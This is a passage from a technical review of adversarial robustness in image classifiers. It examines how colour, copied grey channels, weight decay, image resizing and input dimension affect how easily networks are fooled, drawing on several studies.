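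The grey network was less accurate under every attack except the combined one, which left both networks with almost no accuracy. Its lower clean accuracy does not fully explain this. Under the version of ReColorAdv closer to human vision, the colour network kept 52% of its clean accuracy and the grey network 45%. The attacker had fewer useful changes to choose from against the grey network, yet did more damage. Colour therefore seems to have helped the network more than it helped the attacker. The gaps under the other attacks are all below 3 points, so they are weaker evidence.

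Adversarially trained networks may rely on colour more than networks with standard training do. *The Shape of Events* (Kihara, Yasuki and Taki, 2026) tested ImageNet classifiers trained in colour on grayscale versions of the test photographs. Accuracy fell from 73.9% to 62.4% for a ResNet-34 with standard training, and from 66.0% to 49.5% for an adversarially trained one. No attack was applied, so these drops reflect how much each network depended on colour, not how robust it was.

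The comparison also has a confound. The standard network was trained on images with random alterations, some of them to colour, and the adversarially trained network was trained without most of these alterations. The adversarially trained network may have depended more on colour because it had seen less colour variation.

### Copying one channel into three

Kihara and colleagues trained another of their networks on grey images with three identical channels, a common way to feed grey images to a network built for colour. Copying the channel doesn't change what a given network can do with unaltered images. If the first layer multiplies the three copies of a pixel value x by w₁, w₂ and w₃, the products add up to (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)x, so a one-channel network with these summed weights would give the same output for every unaltered image.

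An attacker who acts before the copying faces that one-channel network. An attacker who acts after it can change the three copies separately. For one pixel in a linear classifier, the largest shifts in the score are

- ℓ∞ budget: ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + |w₃|) after copying, and ε|w₁ + w₂ + w₃| before
- ℓ2 budget: ε√(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²) after copying, and ε|w₁ + w₂ + w₃| before.

With a budget of 0.1, two sets of weights give the following shifts:

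| Weights | ℓ∞, after copying | ℓ∞, before copying | ℓ2, after copying | ℓ2, before copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, −1, 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

In the first row, an attacker who acts after the copying can raise the first and third copies and lower the second, which tints the grey pixel. An attacker who acts before the copying changes all three copies equally, so the second weight's effect opposes that of the other two. In the second row, the weights have the same sign, so changing the copies separately gives the attacker no advantage under an ℓ∞ budget.

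In the last two columns of that row, the attacker who acts before the copying does more damage, even though that attacker has fewer options. Copying a change into three channels multiplies its ℓ2 norm by √3, so the same ℓ2 budget allows a larger change if it applies before the copying. The MSE stays the same, because the squared length and the number of values both triple. With equal MSE budgets, the attacker who acts before the copying is therefore never stronger than the other.

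An experimenter can also apply both steps, converting colour photographs to grayscale and then copying the result into three channels. The table gives the largest factor by which each step can multiply the size of a change.

| Step | ℓ∞ norm | ℓ2 norm | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour to grey | 1 | 0.67 | 1.34 |
| One channel into three | 1 | 1.73 | 1 |
| Colour to grey, then into three | 1 | 1.16 | 1.34 |

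An attacker gains more by acting after the copying when the three weights disagree more. Before training, they disagree a lot because they are random. If each is drawn independently from the same normal distribution with mean zero, an ℓ∞ attack on a linear classifier is on average √3 (about 1.73) times as strong after copying as before it. The advantage after training depends on how much of this disagreement remains.

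### Weights that the images cannot train

Ordinary training does not remove the differences between the first-layer weights for the three copies of a pixel. At each step, the training algorithm changes each weight in proportion to the input value that the weight multiplies. The three copies have the same value, so their weights all receive the same update. If the weights start at 0.05, −0.02 and 0.01 and training adds 0.10 to each, they end at 0.15, 0.08 and 0.11. Their average rises by 0.10, but the differences between them stay the same. The same is true of the three kernels of a convolutional filter, one for each channel.

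Images of 32 by 32 pixels with three identical channels lie in a 1,024-dimensional subspace of the 3,072-dimensional input space. Changes along the other 2,048 dimensions make the channels differ. No training image varies in those directions, so training on these images doesn't teach the network to ignore such changes.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that a network can be vulnerable when its training images lie in a linear subspace that leaves ℓ directions unused. Their network is fully connected, with one hidden layer of m units that output zero when their input is negative. Training changes only the first layer, whose weights start as random draws with variance 1/d, where d is the number of input values.

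Take any image in the subspace, and let k be the number of hidden units that are active for it. With a probability of at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the part of the score's gradient that lies in the unused directions has a length of at least

√(kℓ / (2md))

With copied channels, ℓ/d is 2/3. If half the units are active, the gradient in the unused directions is at least √(1/6), or 0.41, so a change of ℓ2 length 0.5 in the most effective of those directions shifts the score by about 0.2. More images or longer training do not lower this bound, because neither affects the weights in the unused directions.

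Whether such a shift flips the label depends on the size of the score. Melamed and colleagues argue that scores stay modest for at least some training images, because the loss stops pushing a score up once it is fairly high. They also prove that one direction outside the subspace can flip the label of any image in it. The length of the change needed is at most

8√2 × (score) × (m/k′) × √(d/ℓ)

where k′ is the number of active units that push the score towards the other label. This guarantee is too loose to be of much use for copied channels. If k′ is a quarter of m and the score is 1, the limit is about 55, which is the length of an entirely white image with 3,072 values.

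The proof also requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d), which allows only six hidden units for these images. The fully connected network in the 2021 study by Kunhardt and colleagues had 7,500. Melamed and colleagues attribute this condition to their method of proof. The gradient result does not need the condition, but it too covers only perturbations with an ℓ2 budget and networks with one hidden layer in which only the first layer is trained.

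The assumption about subspaces holds exactly for images with copied channels, but only roughly for photographs and digits without them. Melamed and colleagues calculate that 86 components account for 90% of the variance in MNIST, and 98 do in CIFAR-10. These counts are close, which is some evidence against the suggestion by Kunhardt and colleagues that digits are easier to defend because they need fewer components. As a share of the input values, CIFAR-10 needs fewer components than MNIST (98 of 3,072, compared with 86 of 784).

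### Two remedies

If the vulnerability comes from initial weights that never change, smaller initial weights should reduce it. Melamed and colleagues prove that lowering the variance of these weights from 1/d to 1/(2d²) keeps the gradient in the unused directions at or below 1/√d. For d = 3,072 input values, the gradient is then at most 0.018, compared with at least 0.41 at the original variance.

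They tested this on three-layer networks. One set of training images was MNIST digits reduced to 32 components, which leaves most directions unused. They divided the first layer's initial weights by larger and larger factors, then used PGD to attack each trained network on 200 images. Smaller initial weights made the networks more robust to unrestricted changes and to changes outside the 32-component subspace. Smaller weights had almost no effect on attacks confined to that subspace, as the theory predicts.

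The other remedy is ℓ2 regularization, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. In gradient descent it is equivalent to weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. The images do not affect the differences between the three copies' weights, so only the decay does. After T steps with learning rate η and penalty λ, the differences have shrunk by a factor of

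(1 − ηλ)^T

### How long the differences last in practice

Applying this to the MNIST networks of Kunhardt and colleagues gives a rough size for the effect. This estimate is derived from their training settings and is not a finding of the study. They used a weight decay of 0.0005, momentum of 0.9 and 480 steps per epoch. The initial learning rate was 0.01 for LeNet, which trained for 300 epochs, and 0.1 for ResNet50, which trained for 125.

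The derivation assumes that the three input channels are identical and that weight decay applies to the first layer as part of the gradient. Momentum then matters, because it carries part of each update over into later steps. With a momentum of 0.9, each update eventually counts 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times, so the share of the differences that survives each step is about

1 − 10 × η × 0.0005

This is 0.99995 for LeNet and 0.9995 for ResNet50. The derivation also assumes that the learning rate drops to a tenth halfway through training.

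If a fraction r of the initial differences between the three weights remains, and the sums of the three weights keep their initial spread, an ℓ∞ attack made after copying is √(1 + 2r²) times as strong as one made before copying. This factor falls from 1.73 to 1 as the differences disappear.

| Epoch | LeNet, differences left | LeNet, factor | ResNet50, differences left | ResNet50, factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
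| 1 | 98% | 1.71 | 79% | 1.50 |
| 10 | 79% | 1.50 | 9% | 1.01 |
| 25 | 55% | 1.27 | 0.2% | 1.00 |
| 50 | 30% | 1.09 | Below 0.001% | 1.00 |
| Last (300 or 125) | 2% | 1.00 | Below 0.001% | 1.00 |

The fully connected network had the same learning rate and training length as LeNet, so the LeNet columns apply to it too. The factors are probably too high for trained networks, because training tends to increase the sums' influence on the score and leaves the differences as they were. If the learning rate never dropped, LeNet would keep less than 0.1% of its initial differences instead of 2%.

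By this calculation, copied channels could have made the MNIST networks noticeably easier to attack early in training but not at the end. The effect would have lasted longer in LeNet than in ResNet50 only because of the learning rate, so it could distort a comparison of the two after ten epochs. It cannot explain why ResNet50 became so much more robust between epochs 100 and 125, because it would have disappeared from that network long before.

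If the preliminary runs used similar settings and lasted as long, leftover differences between the channels probably don't explain the lower robustness on converted digits either. Without weight decay, however, the differences would never shrink, and the attacker would keep any advantage they give.

### A different pace of learning

Copying also alters training in a way that does not depend on the attack point. Let v be the sum of the three weights, which is all that matters for unaltered images, and let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to v. In a one-channel network, a step of gradient descent with weight decay is

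v ← v − η(G + λv)

With copied channels, each of the three weights moves by −ηG, so their sum moves three times as far:

v ← v − η(3G + λv) = v − 3η(G + (λ/3)v)

The first layer therefore learns as it would in a one-channel network if that layer had three times the learning rate and a third of the weight decay, with or without momentum. Common initialization methods draw smaller weights when there are more inputs, so the sum of the three channels' weights starts with the same spread as the single channel's weight.

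Using the same settings on one-channel and three-channel digits therefore results in slightly different training recipes. The calculation doesn't show whether this makes the network more or less robust, but the two networks could differ in robustness even if the attacker had to change all three copies together. To match the recipes, an experimenter would have to divide the first layer's learning rate by three and multiply its weight decay by three in the three-channel network.

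### Normalizing each channel

After copying, many pipelines normalize the channels by subtracting a mean from each value and dividing by a standard deviation. If the mean and standard deviation are the same for all three channels, the copies remain identical and the argument about untrained weights still holds.

Kihara and colleagues instead normalized their grey images with the standard ImageNet statistics, which differ for red, green and blue. The three copies then differ slightly in scale and offset, so their weights no longer receive identical updates. But the three values at each pixel still depend on a single grey value. For a fully connected first layer and images of 32 by 32 pixels, this normalization adds only one direction to those the training images use, leaving 2,047 unused instead of 2,048. The unused directions also tilt slightly, so they no longer correspond exactly to changes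 that add up to zero across the copies.

Normalization also rescales perturbations. The ImageNet standard deviations are about 0.22 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a change of 8/255 before normalization becomes a change of about 0.14 after it. An attacker who is allowed 8/255 after normalization can therefore change the original pixels less than a quarter as much as one who is allowed 8/255 before it.

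### Networks that have already learned colour

Chest X-rays have one channel, but networks pretrained on colour photographs take three, so copying the X-ray's channel into all three is a convenient way to fine-tune these networks. The differences between a pretrained network's three sets of first-layer weights come from what it learned about colour, not from random initialisation.

Because identical copies give the three sets of weights identical updates, fine-tuning cannot change the differences between them except through weight decay, and a short run at a low learning rate leaves most of them in place. An attacker who acts after the copying could therefore tint an X-ray and exploit the network's response to colour, even though X-rays have no colour, but an attacker who can only alter the original one-channel scan could not. Adding the three sets of weights together to make a one-channel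 network would prevent this attack without changing the output for any unaltered X-ray, provided the copies are identical when they reach the first layer.

These predictions come from the algebra. None of the experiments described so far tests them directly, because none trains one-channel and three-channel versions of a network on the same grey images with the image size and the rest of the design fixed. Laidlaw and Feizi compared colour images with grey ones, which changes the information in the images, and the preliminary runs of Kunhardt and colleagues changed more than the number of channels.

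Part of the effect could be measured without training a new network. An experimenter could take a network already trained on copied channels and attack it in two ways, once changing the three channels independently and once making the same change to all three. Any difference in robust accuracy would come from the attacker's ability to change the copies separately. It would not include the effect of copying on how fast the network learns, because both attacks would use the same trained network.

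## What does resizing change?

Copying one channel into three gives a network more input values without adding anything to the picture. Enlarging an image does the same, because the extra pixels only repeat or blend the old ones. Shrinking an image removes detail that the network might have used. Researchers often describe both enlarging and shrinking as a change in input dimension, the number of values the network receives, but the two test different things. If networks are easier to fool on enlarged images, the content of the pictures cannot be the reason, because enlarging adds none. Shrinking reduces both the number of values and the detail, so either could be the reason if networks are harder to fool on shrunken images.

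### Enlarging does not make the task harder

The simplest way to enlarge an image is to replace each pixel with a block of b by b identical copies. If a classifier for the small images withstands any change of up to ε per pixel, we can classify an enlarged image by averaging each block and passing the result to that classifier. An attacker who changes each pixel of the enlarged image by at most ε changes each average by at most ε, so the attack still fails. No classifier can do better on the enlarged images than the best one does on the small ones, because an attacker can find a change that works on the small image and copy it into the blocks.

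The same argument gives a different result in the ℓ2 norm, because copying a change into the blocks multiplies its length by b, and averaging the blocks divides the length of any change by at least b. The best classifier for enlarged images can therefore withstand ℓ2 changes b times as long as the best classifier for the original images can, while the MSE it withstands stays the same.

In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) used MNIST digits with duplicated pixels as an example of images whose robustness has no fundamental link to their dimension. They argue that vulnerability comes mainly from the data distribution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the example too simple to settle the matter. Duplicating pixels adds no new detail, unlike taking a photograph at a higher resolution.

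Linear classifiers behave much as the argument predicts. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) trained one linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s at 28 by 28 pixels and another at 200 by 200, with a little noise added to every pixel. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took changes with an ℓ2 length of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. The second length is 6.7 times the first, close to the ratio of the image sides (7.1). The mean squared change per pixel was almost the same, at 0.027 and 0.024, and the changes looked equally strong.

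The result contradicts the argument by Goodfellow and colleagues that more input values make a linear classifier easier to fool. Tanay and Griffin point out that the classifier's score and the shift an attacker can cause in it grow at the same rate as the number of values increases, so the attacker gains nothing. They also describe images of 100 by 100 pixels whose left half is noise and whose right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier for these images has 10,000 inputs but no adversarial examples, because changing its answer means visibly turning the right half grey.

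### Why untrained networks become easier to fool

The weights of a trained linear classifier follow the shapes of the digits. An untrained network has random weights, so its vulnerability does depend on the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) calculated how strongly in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*.

Take a single unit that multiplies each of d input values by a weight and adds the results. Standard initialization draws the weights with a mean of zero and a variance of 1/d, so that the sum has the same spread however many inputs there are. A typical weight then has a size of about 1/√d. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the largest shift an attacker can cause is ε times the sum of the absolute weights:

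ε × d × 0.8/√d = 0.8 × ε × √d

The 0.8 is the average absolute value of a normal variable with a variance of 1. The shift grows from about 22ε with 784 inputs to about 44ε with 3,072, while the spread of the scores stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues predicted growth in proportion to the number of inputs because they kept the average size of the weights fixed.

In a deep network, a change to one input value reaches the output along many paths. Suppose a fully connected network has d inputs, one hidden layer of 100 units and another of 50. Each input has 100 × 50 = 5,000 paths to an output. Each weight starts with a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its unit, and about half the units are active for any image. On average, one path therefore contributes

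(1/d) × (1/100) × (1/50)

to the squared derivative of the output with respect to that input. The products of different paths average to zero because the weights are independent, so the total for 5,000 paths is 1/d. The widths of the hidden layers have cancelled out. Each derivative has a typical size of 1/√d, as for the single unit, and the ℓ1 norm of the gradient (the sum of the d absolute derivatives) grows as √d.

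This growth is the same whichever norm is used, as long as the attacks stay equally visible. The ℓ2 norm of the gradient does not depend on d, but a change of fixed size per pixel has an ℓ2 length proportional to √d, so its effect again grows as √d.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the result for networks built from fully connected and convolutional layers in any order, and conclude that vulnerability at initialization is almost independent of architecture. They expect the same principles to apply to residual networks, which their theorems do not cover. Average pooling, which replaces a group of neighbouring values with their mean, is an exception. Its fixed weights are smaller than the random ones the theory assumes, so it weakens the gradient. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested three ways of reducing the image inside a convolutional network, training 20 networks on CIFAR-10 for each.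 Networks with average pooling were harder to fool than those that skipped positions or kept the largest value in each group, at nearly the same clean accuracy, but they were still more vulnerable than the theory predicted. A small change of architecture can therefore affect robustness even when the image size is fixed.

### A naive prediction for enlarged digits

If trained networks kept the √d growth, converting MNIST would make them easier to fool by these factors:

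| Format of the digits | Input values | Factor from height and width | Factor from channels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 × 1 | 784 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 | 1.14 | 1.73 | 2.0 |
| 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 | 8 | 1.73 | 13.9 |

A factor of 2.0 means that an attacker needs half the budget to shift the score by the same amount. In preliminary runs by Kunhardt and colleagues, networks were likewise less robust on converted digits than on the originals.

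Trained networks need not follow the prediction, because the theorems describe random weights, which training changes. Most of the factor of 2.0 comes from the copied channels, and weight decay can remove that part over a long training run. Enlargement also does no harm to some classifiers, such as the one that averages each block. The prediction also assumes that the attacker acts after the conversion.

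### Photographs enlarged without new detail

To see whether the growth persists after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels. They trained networks with eight convolutional layers and the same number of weights at every size. They spread out the pixels that each filter reads, by a factor of 8 at the largest size, so that the filters covered the same part of the image.

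Clean accuracy was the same at all four sizes. After standard training, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient on test images still grew in proportion to √d, and the networks became easier to fool. The best possible classifier is equally robust at every size, so this extra vulnerability comes from the networks and their training. The paper also argues that the classifiers are at fault, not the images.

On the training images, however, the gradients shrank during training until they no longer depended on image size, even without adversarial training. They grew on the test images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that, away from its training images, a network tends to return to the large gradients it had at initialization.

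Adversarial training can remove the dependence of vulnerability on image size, but only if it is strong enough. With weak PGD training, vulnerability still grew with image size, though more slowly. As the training attacks got stronger, the growth slowed further and eventually stopped, at about the point where clean accuracy began to fall. For a given clean accuracy, adversarially trained networks were about equally vulnerable at every size, as if the photographs had not been enlarged.

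Two features of the experiment limit how far its results generalize. The attack had a budget of only 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of one step on the 0-to-255 scale, so the experiment shows only how networks respond to extremely small changes. Also, the first layer's filters read pixels eight apart, so they took only one pixel from each copied block and could not average the copies. A network with larger filters might have lost less robustness.

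### Directions the images never use

Copied pixels, like copied channels, leave most directions of the input space unused. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) connects vulnerability to the number of unused directions. This number is the gap g = D − d, where the ambient dimension D is the number of input values and the intrinsic dimension d is the number of directions in which the images vary locally.

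Melamed and colleagues had traced the weakness in unused directions to initial weights that training leaves in place. Haldar and colleagues object that in a network trained to convergence those leftover weights no longer matter. In their model, the images form clusters, and each cluster also has a small random offset of its own in the unused directions. The offsets say nothing about what the picture shows, but they differ between clusters, so the network learns to use them. For a network with one hidden layer, trained to convergence, they prove that a change outside the directions the images use can flip the label. In the ℓ∞ norm, the size of the change needed is, up to a constant factor, at most

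d × √(2 log(2g)) / (c × g × τ)

where τ is the size of the offset per input value and c is the share of clusters that belong to the less common class. The theory allows τ to shrink as 1/√D, in which case the limit falls roughly as √(log g / g). If g rises from 3,000 to 150,000 and everything else stays the same, the limit becomes about six times smaller. Changes along the directions that the images do use have no such tendency towards zero. In the ℓ2 norm, the limit for the unused directions levels off as the gap widens.

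In an experiment on MNIST, every digit was given the same grey border, and the border's width was varied. An identical border preserves the distances between images, but an attacker can change it. As the border widened, smaller changes were enough to fool a convolutional network, both in the ℓ∞ norm and, up to a point, in the ℓ2 norm. Fashion-MNIST gave the same pattern under ℓ∞ attacks. A border that never changes works like an additional constant in the network's score, and an attacker who alters the border alters that constant. Padding digits from 28 to 32 pixels a side can therefore make a network easier to fool, at least if the attacker can change the padding.

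The gap does not explain why digits are easier to defend than photographs. Haldar and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of each dataset by three methods:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Local principal components | 38 | 9 |
| Maximum likelihood | 13.4 | 27.7 |
| Two nearest neighbours | 14.9 | 31.7 |

After Kunhardt and colleagues converted the digits, both datasets had 3,072 input values and a gap of more than 3,000 between that number and their intrinsic dimension, yet the digits were still far easier to defend. Two of the three methods for estimating intrinsic dimension give CIFAR-10 the higher value, so by this theory it should be more robust than the digits.

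### Shrinking real photographs

Shrinking images changes what a network can learn as well as how many values an attacker can alter. In the same paper, Haldar and colleagues took ImageNet photographs of dogs and churches at 320, 128 and 64 pixels a side and trained ResNet18 networks from 30 random starts to tell them apart. Accuracy was about 99% at each size, but under PGD attacks with budgets of up to 16/255, the networks trained on larger photographs were easier to fool. From the smallest size to the largest, the number of input values rose 25-fold, while the estimated intrinsic dimension hardly changed, going from 28.9 to 31.3 by the method that gave the highest values.

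The paper presents this as support for its theory. But an estimate of intrinsic dimension counts directions and does not show which features a network relies on. Fur and brickwork are visible at 320 pixels and mostly gone at 64. A network trained on the larger photographs may use these fine textures, which an attacker can imitate with small changes.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also shrank about 80,000 ImageNet photographs, in 12 classes, from an original size of 256 by 256 pixels. Vulnerability depended on input dimension much as it had for the enlarged CIFAR-10 images. After adversarial training, however, the full-size photographs gave a better combination of clean accuracy and robustness than the shrunken ones, so shrinking images as a defence would have made that combination worse. The networks had used the additional detail without becoming as vulnerable as their larger inputs would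 suggest.

Very small images can also be easier to attack. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) resized MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN images with bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels. They trained convolutional networks on each version without any defence, then counted how many correctly classified images stayed correct under attack. Robustness generally fell as the images grew. It also fell when they became very small, except under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a change with a small ℓ2 norm.

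Sun and colleagues suspect that networks overfit when the images are tiny, since clean accuracy also fell. Contrast may matter too. When a digit becomes very small, ink and paper blend into grey, and Ding and colleagues had found that softer digits are harder to defend against ℓ∞ attacks. Whatever the cause, robustness does not simply depend on the number of input values, and a study covering only a narrow range of sizes could find a trend in either direction.

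### The largest test so far

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran the most extensive comparison. They shrank large images to 400, 256, 128 and 64 pixels a side, changing the resolution while keeping each image's subject and label the same. They used three datasets. VegSeed contains 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and Food-30 contains 15,000 photographs of 30 kinds of food. ResynthDB contains 17,411 artificial images, and the task is to tell which of ten image generators made each one.

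They trained four network designs on each dataset at each size. Three were convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet (MobileNet, EfficientNet and ResNet50). The fourth was a small trainable classifier on top of CLIP, a frozen image encoder pretrained on captioned pictures. Each design had four versions: with standard training, with adversarial training, with JPEG compression of the input, and with a step that tries to denoise the input. This made 192 networks, each trained and tested at a single resolution.

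The researchers attacked every network with a form of PGD tuned to find the smallest change that fooled it. They measured robustness by the MSE that was enough to fool the network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives this MSE, in millionths, for the most robust network at each size.

| Dataset | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels | Fall from 64 to 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
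| VegSeed | 667 | 100 | 73.6 | 43.2 | 15-fold |
| Food-30 | 316 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.8 | 6-fold |
| ResynthDB | 71.1 | 37.5 | 6.48 | 3.08 | 23-fold |

Larger images were easier to attack on every dataset. The trend extended beyond the best networks. On Food-30, the MSE fell with every increase in image size for all 16 combinations of design and training. On ResynthDB, it fell with 46 of the 48 increases.

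These figures mix architectures, because the most robust network was not always the same one. On Food-30, it was the adversarially trained ResNet50 at every size. On VegSeed, it was an adversarially trained EfficientNet at 64 pixels and the ResNet50 at the other sizes. The ResNet50's MSE on VegSeed fell only 2.3-fold from 128 to 400 pixels. On ResynthDB, the most robust design changed twice, from the adversarially trained MobileNet at 64 pixels to CLIP and JPEG compression at 400 pixels. The fall in MSE can be much steeper for a single network across all sizes, and for the MobileNet it was more than 300-fold.

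The effect also held for targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong label. Against the most robust networks, these attacks needed 2.2 to 3.9 times the MSE of untargeted attacks, averaged over the possible targets. For Food-30, the ratio fell from 3.6 at 64 pixels to 2.6 at 400. It also fell overall for VegSeed, but for ResynthDB it rose again at the larger sizes. The absolute difference in MSE between targeted and untargeted attacks shrank on all three datasets as the images grew.

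Part of the trend may come from which images the measure includes. It counts only images that the network classified correctly without an attack, and networks typically had lower clean accuracy at small sizes. The images that a network still classifies correctly at 64 pixels are probably easier, and may also take a larger change to misclassify. Testing all sizes on only the images that every network classified correctly would remove this difference.

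### MSE and ℓ2 can give opposite verdicts

Multiplying an MSE by the number of values and taking the square root gives the ℓ2 length of the same change. Here are the results for the adversarially trained ResNet50 on Food-30:

| Pixels a side | Input values | MSE (millionths) | Typical change per value, 0-to-255 scale | ℓ2 length | ℓ2 length of the 64-pixel change, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
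| 64 | 12,288 | 316 | 4.5 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| 128 | 49,152 | 149 | 3.1 | 2.71 | 3.94 |
| 256 | 196,608 | 86.5 | 2.4 | 4.12 | 7.88 |
| 400 | 480,000 | 56.8 | 1.9 | 5.22 | 12.3 |

From the same attacks, a researcher could conclude that the network is easier or harder to fool at 400 pixels than at 64, depending on whether they reported MSE or ℓ2 length. It is more than five times easier to fool at 400 pixels by MSE, but 2.6 times harder by ℓ2 length.

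The last column shows why the ℓ2 length is misleading here. If we enlarged the change that fools the network at 64 pixels to 400, it would look the same but have 400/64 = 6.25 times the length, or 12.3. At 400 pixels, the attacker needs a length of only 5.22. The larger image is therefore easier to attack at the same visible strength, and the MSE is the more useful measure. For the same reason, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues let ℓ2 budgets grow with √d when they compare image sizes.

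The MSE is not a perfect measure of visibility either. A fine speckle and a broad stain can have the same MSE, although the eye is not equally sensitive to both. An attacker can use finer patterns at 400 pixels than at 64. If people view both pictures at the same physical size, those finer patterns may be harder to see than coarser ones with the same MSE.

On ResynthDB, switching from MSE to ℓ2 length does not always reverse the conclusion. An image has 39 times as many values at 400 pixels as at 64, so the ℓ2 length falls only if the MSE falls more than 39-fold. The table compares the three adversarially trained convolutional networks.

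| Network | Food-30, fall in MSE | Food-30, ℓ2 length from 64 to 400 | ResynthDB, fall in MSE | ResynthDB, ℓ2 length from 64 to 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 14-fold | 0.76 to 1.26 | 342-fold | 0.93 to 0.32 |
| ResNet50 | 6-fold | 1.97 to 5.22 | 235-fold | 0.80 to 0.32 |
| EfficientNet | 14-fold | 0.69 to 1.18 | 23-fold | 0.65 to 0.85 |

On Food-30, the ℓ2 length rose for all three architectures under all four kinds of training or defence. On ResynthDB, it rose for EfficientNet and fell for ResNet50 under all four. For MobileNet, it fell under three and stayed level with JPEG compression. ResNet50 therefore lost less robustness than EfficientNet when the Food-30 photographs were enlarged, but much more when the generated ResynthDB pictures were. The effect of resolution depends on the combination of data and architecture.

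Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest the effect is strongest on ResynthDB because that task relies on weaker cues. An image generator may leave only faint traces, and shrinking a picture to 64 pixels probably removes many of them. A network trained on the small pictures would have to rely on coarser cues, which take a larger change to disturb.

Some of the changes on ResynthDB are too small to store in an ordinary image file. For the ResNet50 with standard training, the MSE at 400 pixels was 0.053 millionths, which corresponds to a typical change of about 0.06 on the 0-to-255 scale. Image files that store whole-number pixel values would round most such changes away, unless the attacker concentrated them in a few pixels. An attacker who has to submit a file would therefore need a larger change, so the figures overstate how much resolution helps that attacker.

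### A network that always receives the same size

Tests on CLIP can separate the effect of image detail from the effect of the number of inputs. CLIP's pipeline resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so the encoder receives 150,528 values whether the original was 64 or 400 pixels on a side. If larger images were easier to attack only because they give the network more inputs, CLIP should have been equally vulnerable at every original size.

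With standard training, the MSE needed to fool the CLIP classifier fell 6.5-fold on Food-30 and 26-fold on ResynthDB between 64 and 400 pixels. The √d theory cannot explain these falls, because neither the number of inputs nor the encoder's weights changed. The detail in the pictures did change, and so did the small classifier trained on top of the encoder.

The comparison also depends on whether the attacks came before or after the resizing. Before resizing, an attacker controls only 12,288 values in a 64-pixel image, and the enlargement smooths any changes. In a 400-pixel image, the attacker controls 480,000 values. If the attacks came before the resizing, part of the fall reflects this greater freedom. If they came after it, every attacker had the same freedom, and only the pictures and the small classifier can explain the difference.

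### Why adversarial training did not remove the effect here

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that their adversarially trained networks still became easier to fool as resolution increased, whereas strong PGD training had removed this effect on enlarged CIFAR-10 images. Haldar and colleagues would also expect adversarial training to remove it, because they argue that attacked training images spread into every direction of the input space and leave no unused directions to exploit.

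One likely reason for the difference is that real high-resolution photographs contain fragile detail that copied pixels do not. Another is that the training attack stopped as soon as it found a change that fooled the network, so the network was not trained to resist attacks with a fixed budget. The attack also took at most 200 steps of size 0.01. If that size is an ℓ2 length, the attack could change an image by at most 2, which is an MSE of 326 millionths at 64 pixels but only 8.3 millionths at 400. The larger images would then have received much weaker adversarial training by the study's measure. Even so, the average error per value in the Food-30 ResNet50 attacks fell by a factor of only 2.4, far less than the 6.25 the √d rule predicts.

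### Is high-dimensional space itself to blame?

Some theorists argue that adversarial examples follow from geometry, whatever the classifier. In a space with many dimensions, almost every point lies close to the boundary of any region that fills no more than half the space. Shafahi and colleagues turned this into a guarantee for images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Take a class whose label the classifier assigns to at most half of all possible images. A random image from that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε, with a probability of at least

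1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

in the form that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give after correcting an error in the exponent. U is the highest density of the class. It equals 1 if the class is spread evenly over all possible images and is larger if the class is concentrated in a small part of the space.

If the images are evenly spread and ε = 1, at least 99.3% of them are misclassified or can be attacked, no matter how good the classifier is. The formula does not include the number of pixels, so a change of length 1 is also enough for larger images, where it alters each pixel less. In a colour image of 400 by 400 pixels, each colour value typically changes by less than 0.4 on the 0-to-255 scale.

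Real photographs are far from evenly spread. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how much of the space each class occupies by drawing a box around its images, aligned with the directions in which they vary most. They needed more images than dimensions, so they made at least 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering the originals. For an average class of Food-30 at 64 pixels a side, with n = 12,288 values, the volume of the box was about e^(−1.53n). U must then be at least e^(1.53n), so the guarantee gives no information until πε² exceeds 1.53n, which means an MSE of about 0.49. An MSE of 0.25 is enough to turn any image uniformly grey. The theorem therefore tells us nothing about small changes to these photographs.

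Higher resolution weakens the guarantee further. The exponent for Food-30 rose from 0.82 per value at 32 pixels a side to 2.27 at 96, and it also rose on the other two datasets. As the images grow, the classes occupy a smaller share of the space, so robust classifiers are not ruled out. The trained networks nevertheless became easier to fool. The estimates depend on the artificial variations used to fill out each class, but they would have to be wrong by an enormous factor to restore the guarantee.

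Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that high input dimension is a fundamental factor in how easily attackers fool networks, but leave open whether its effect comes from the geometry, the images or the networks.

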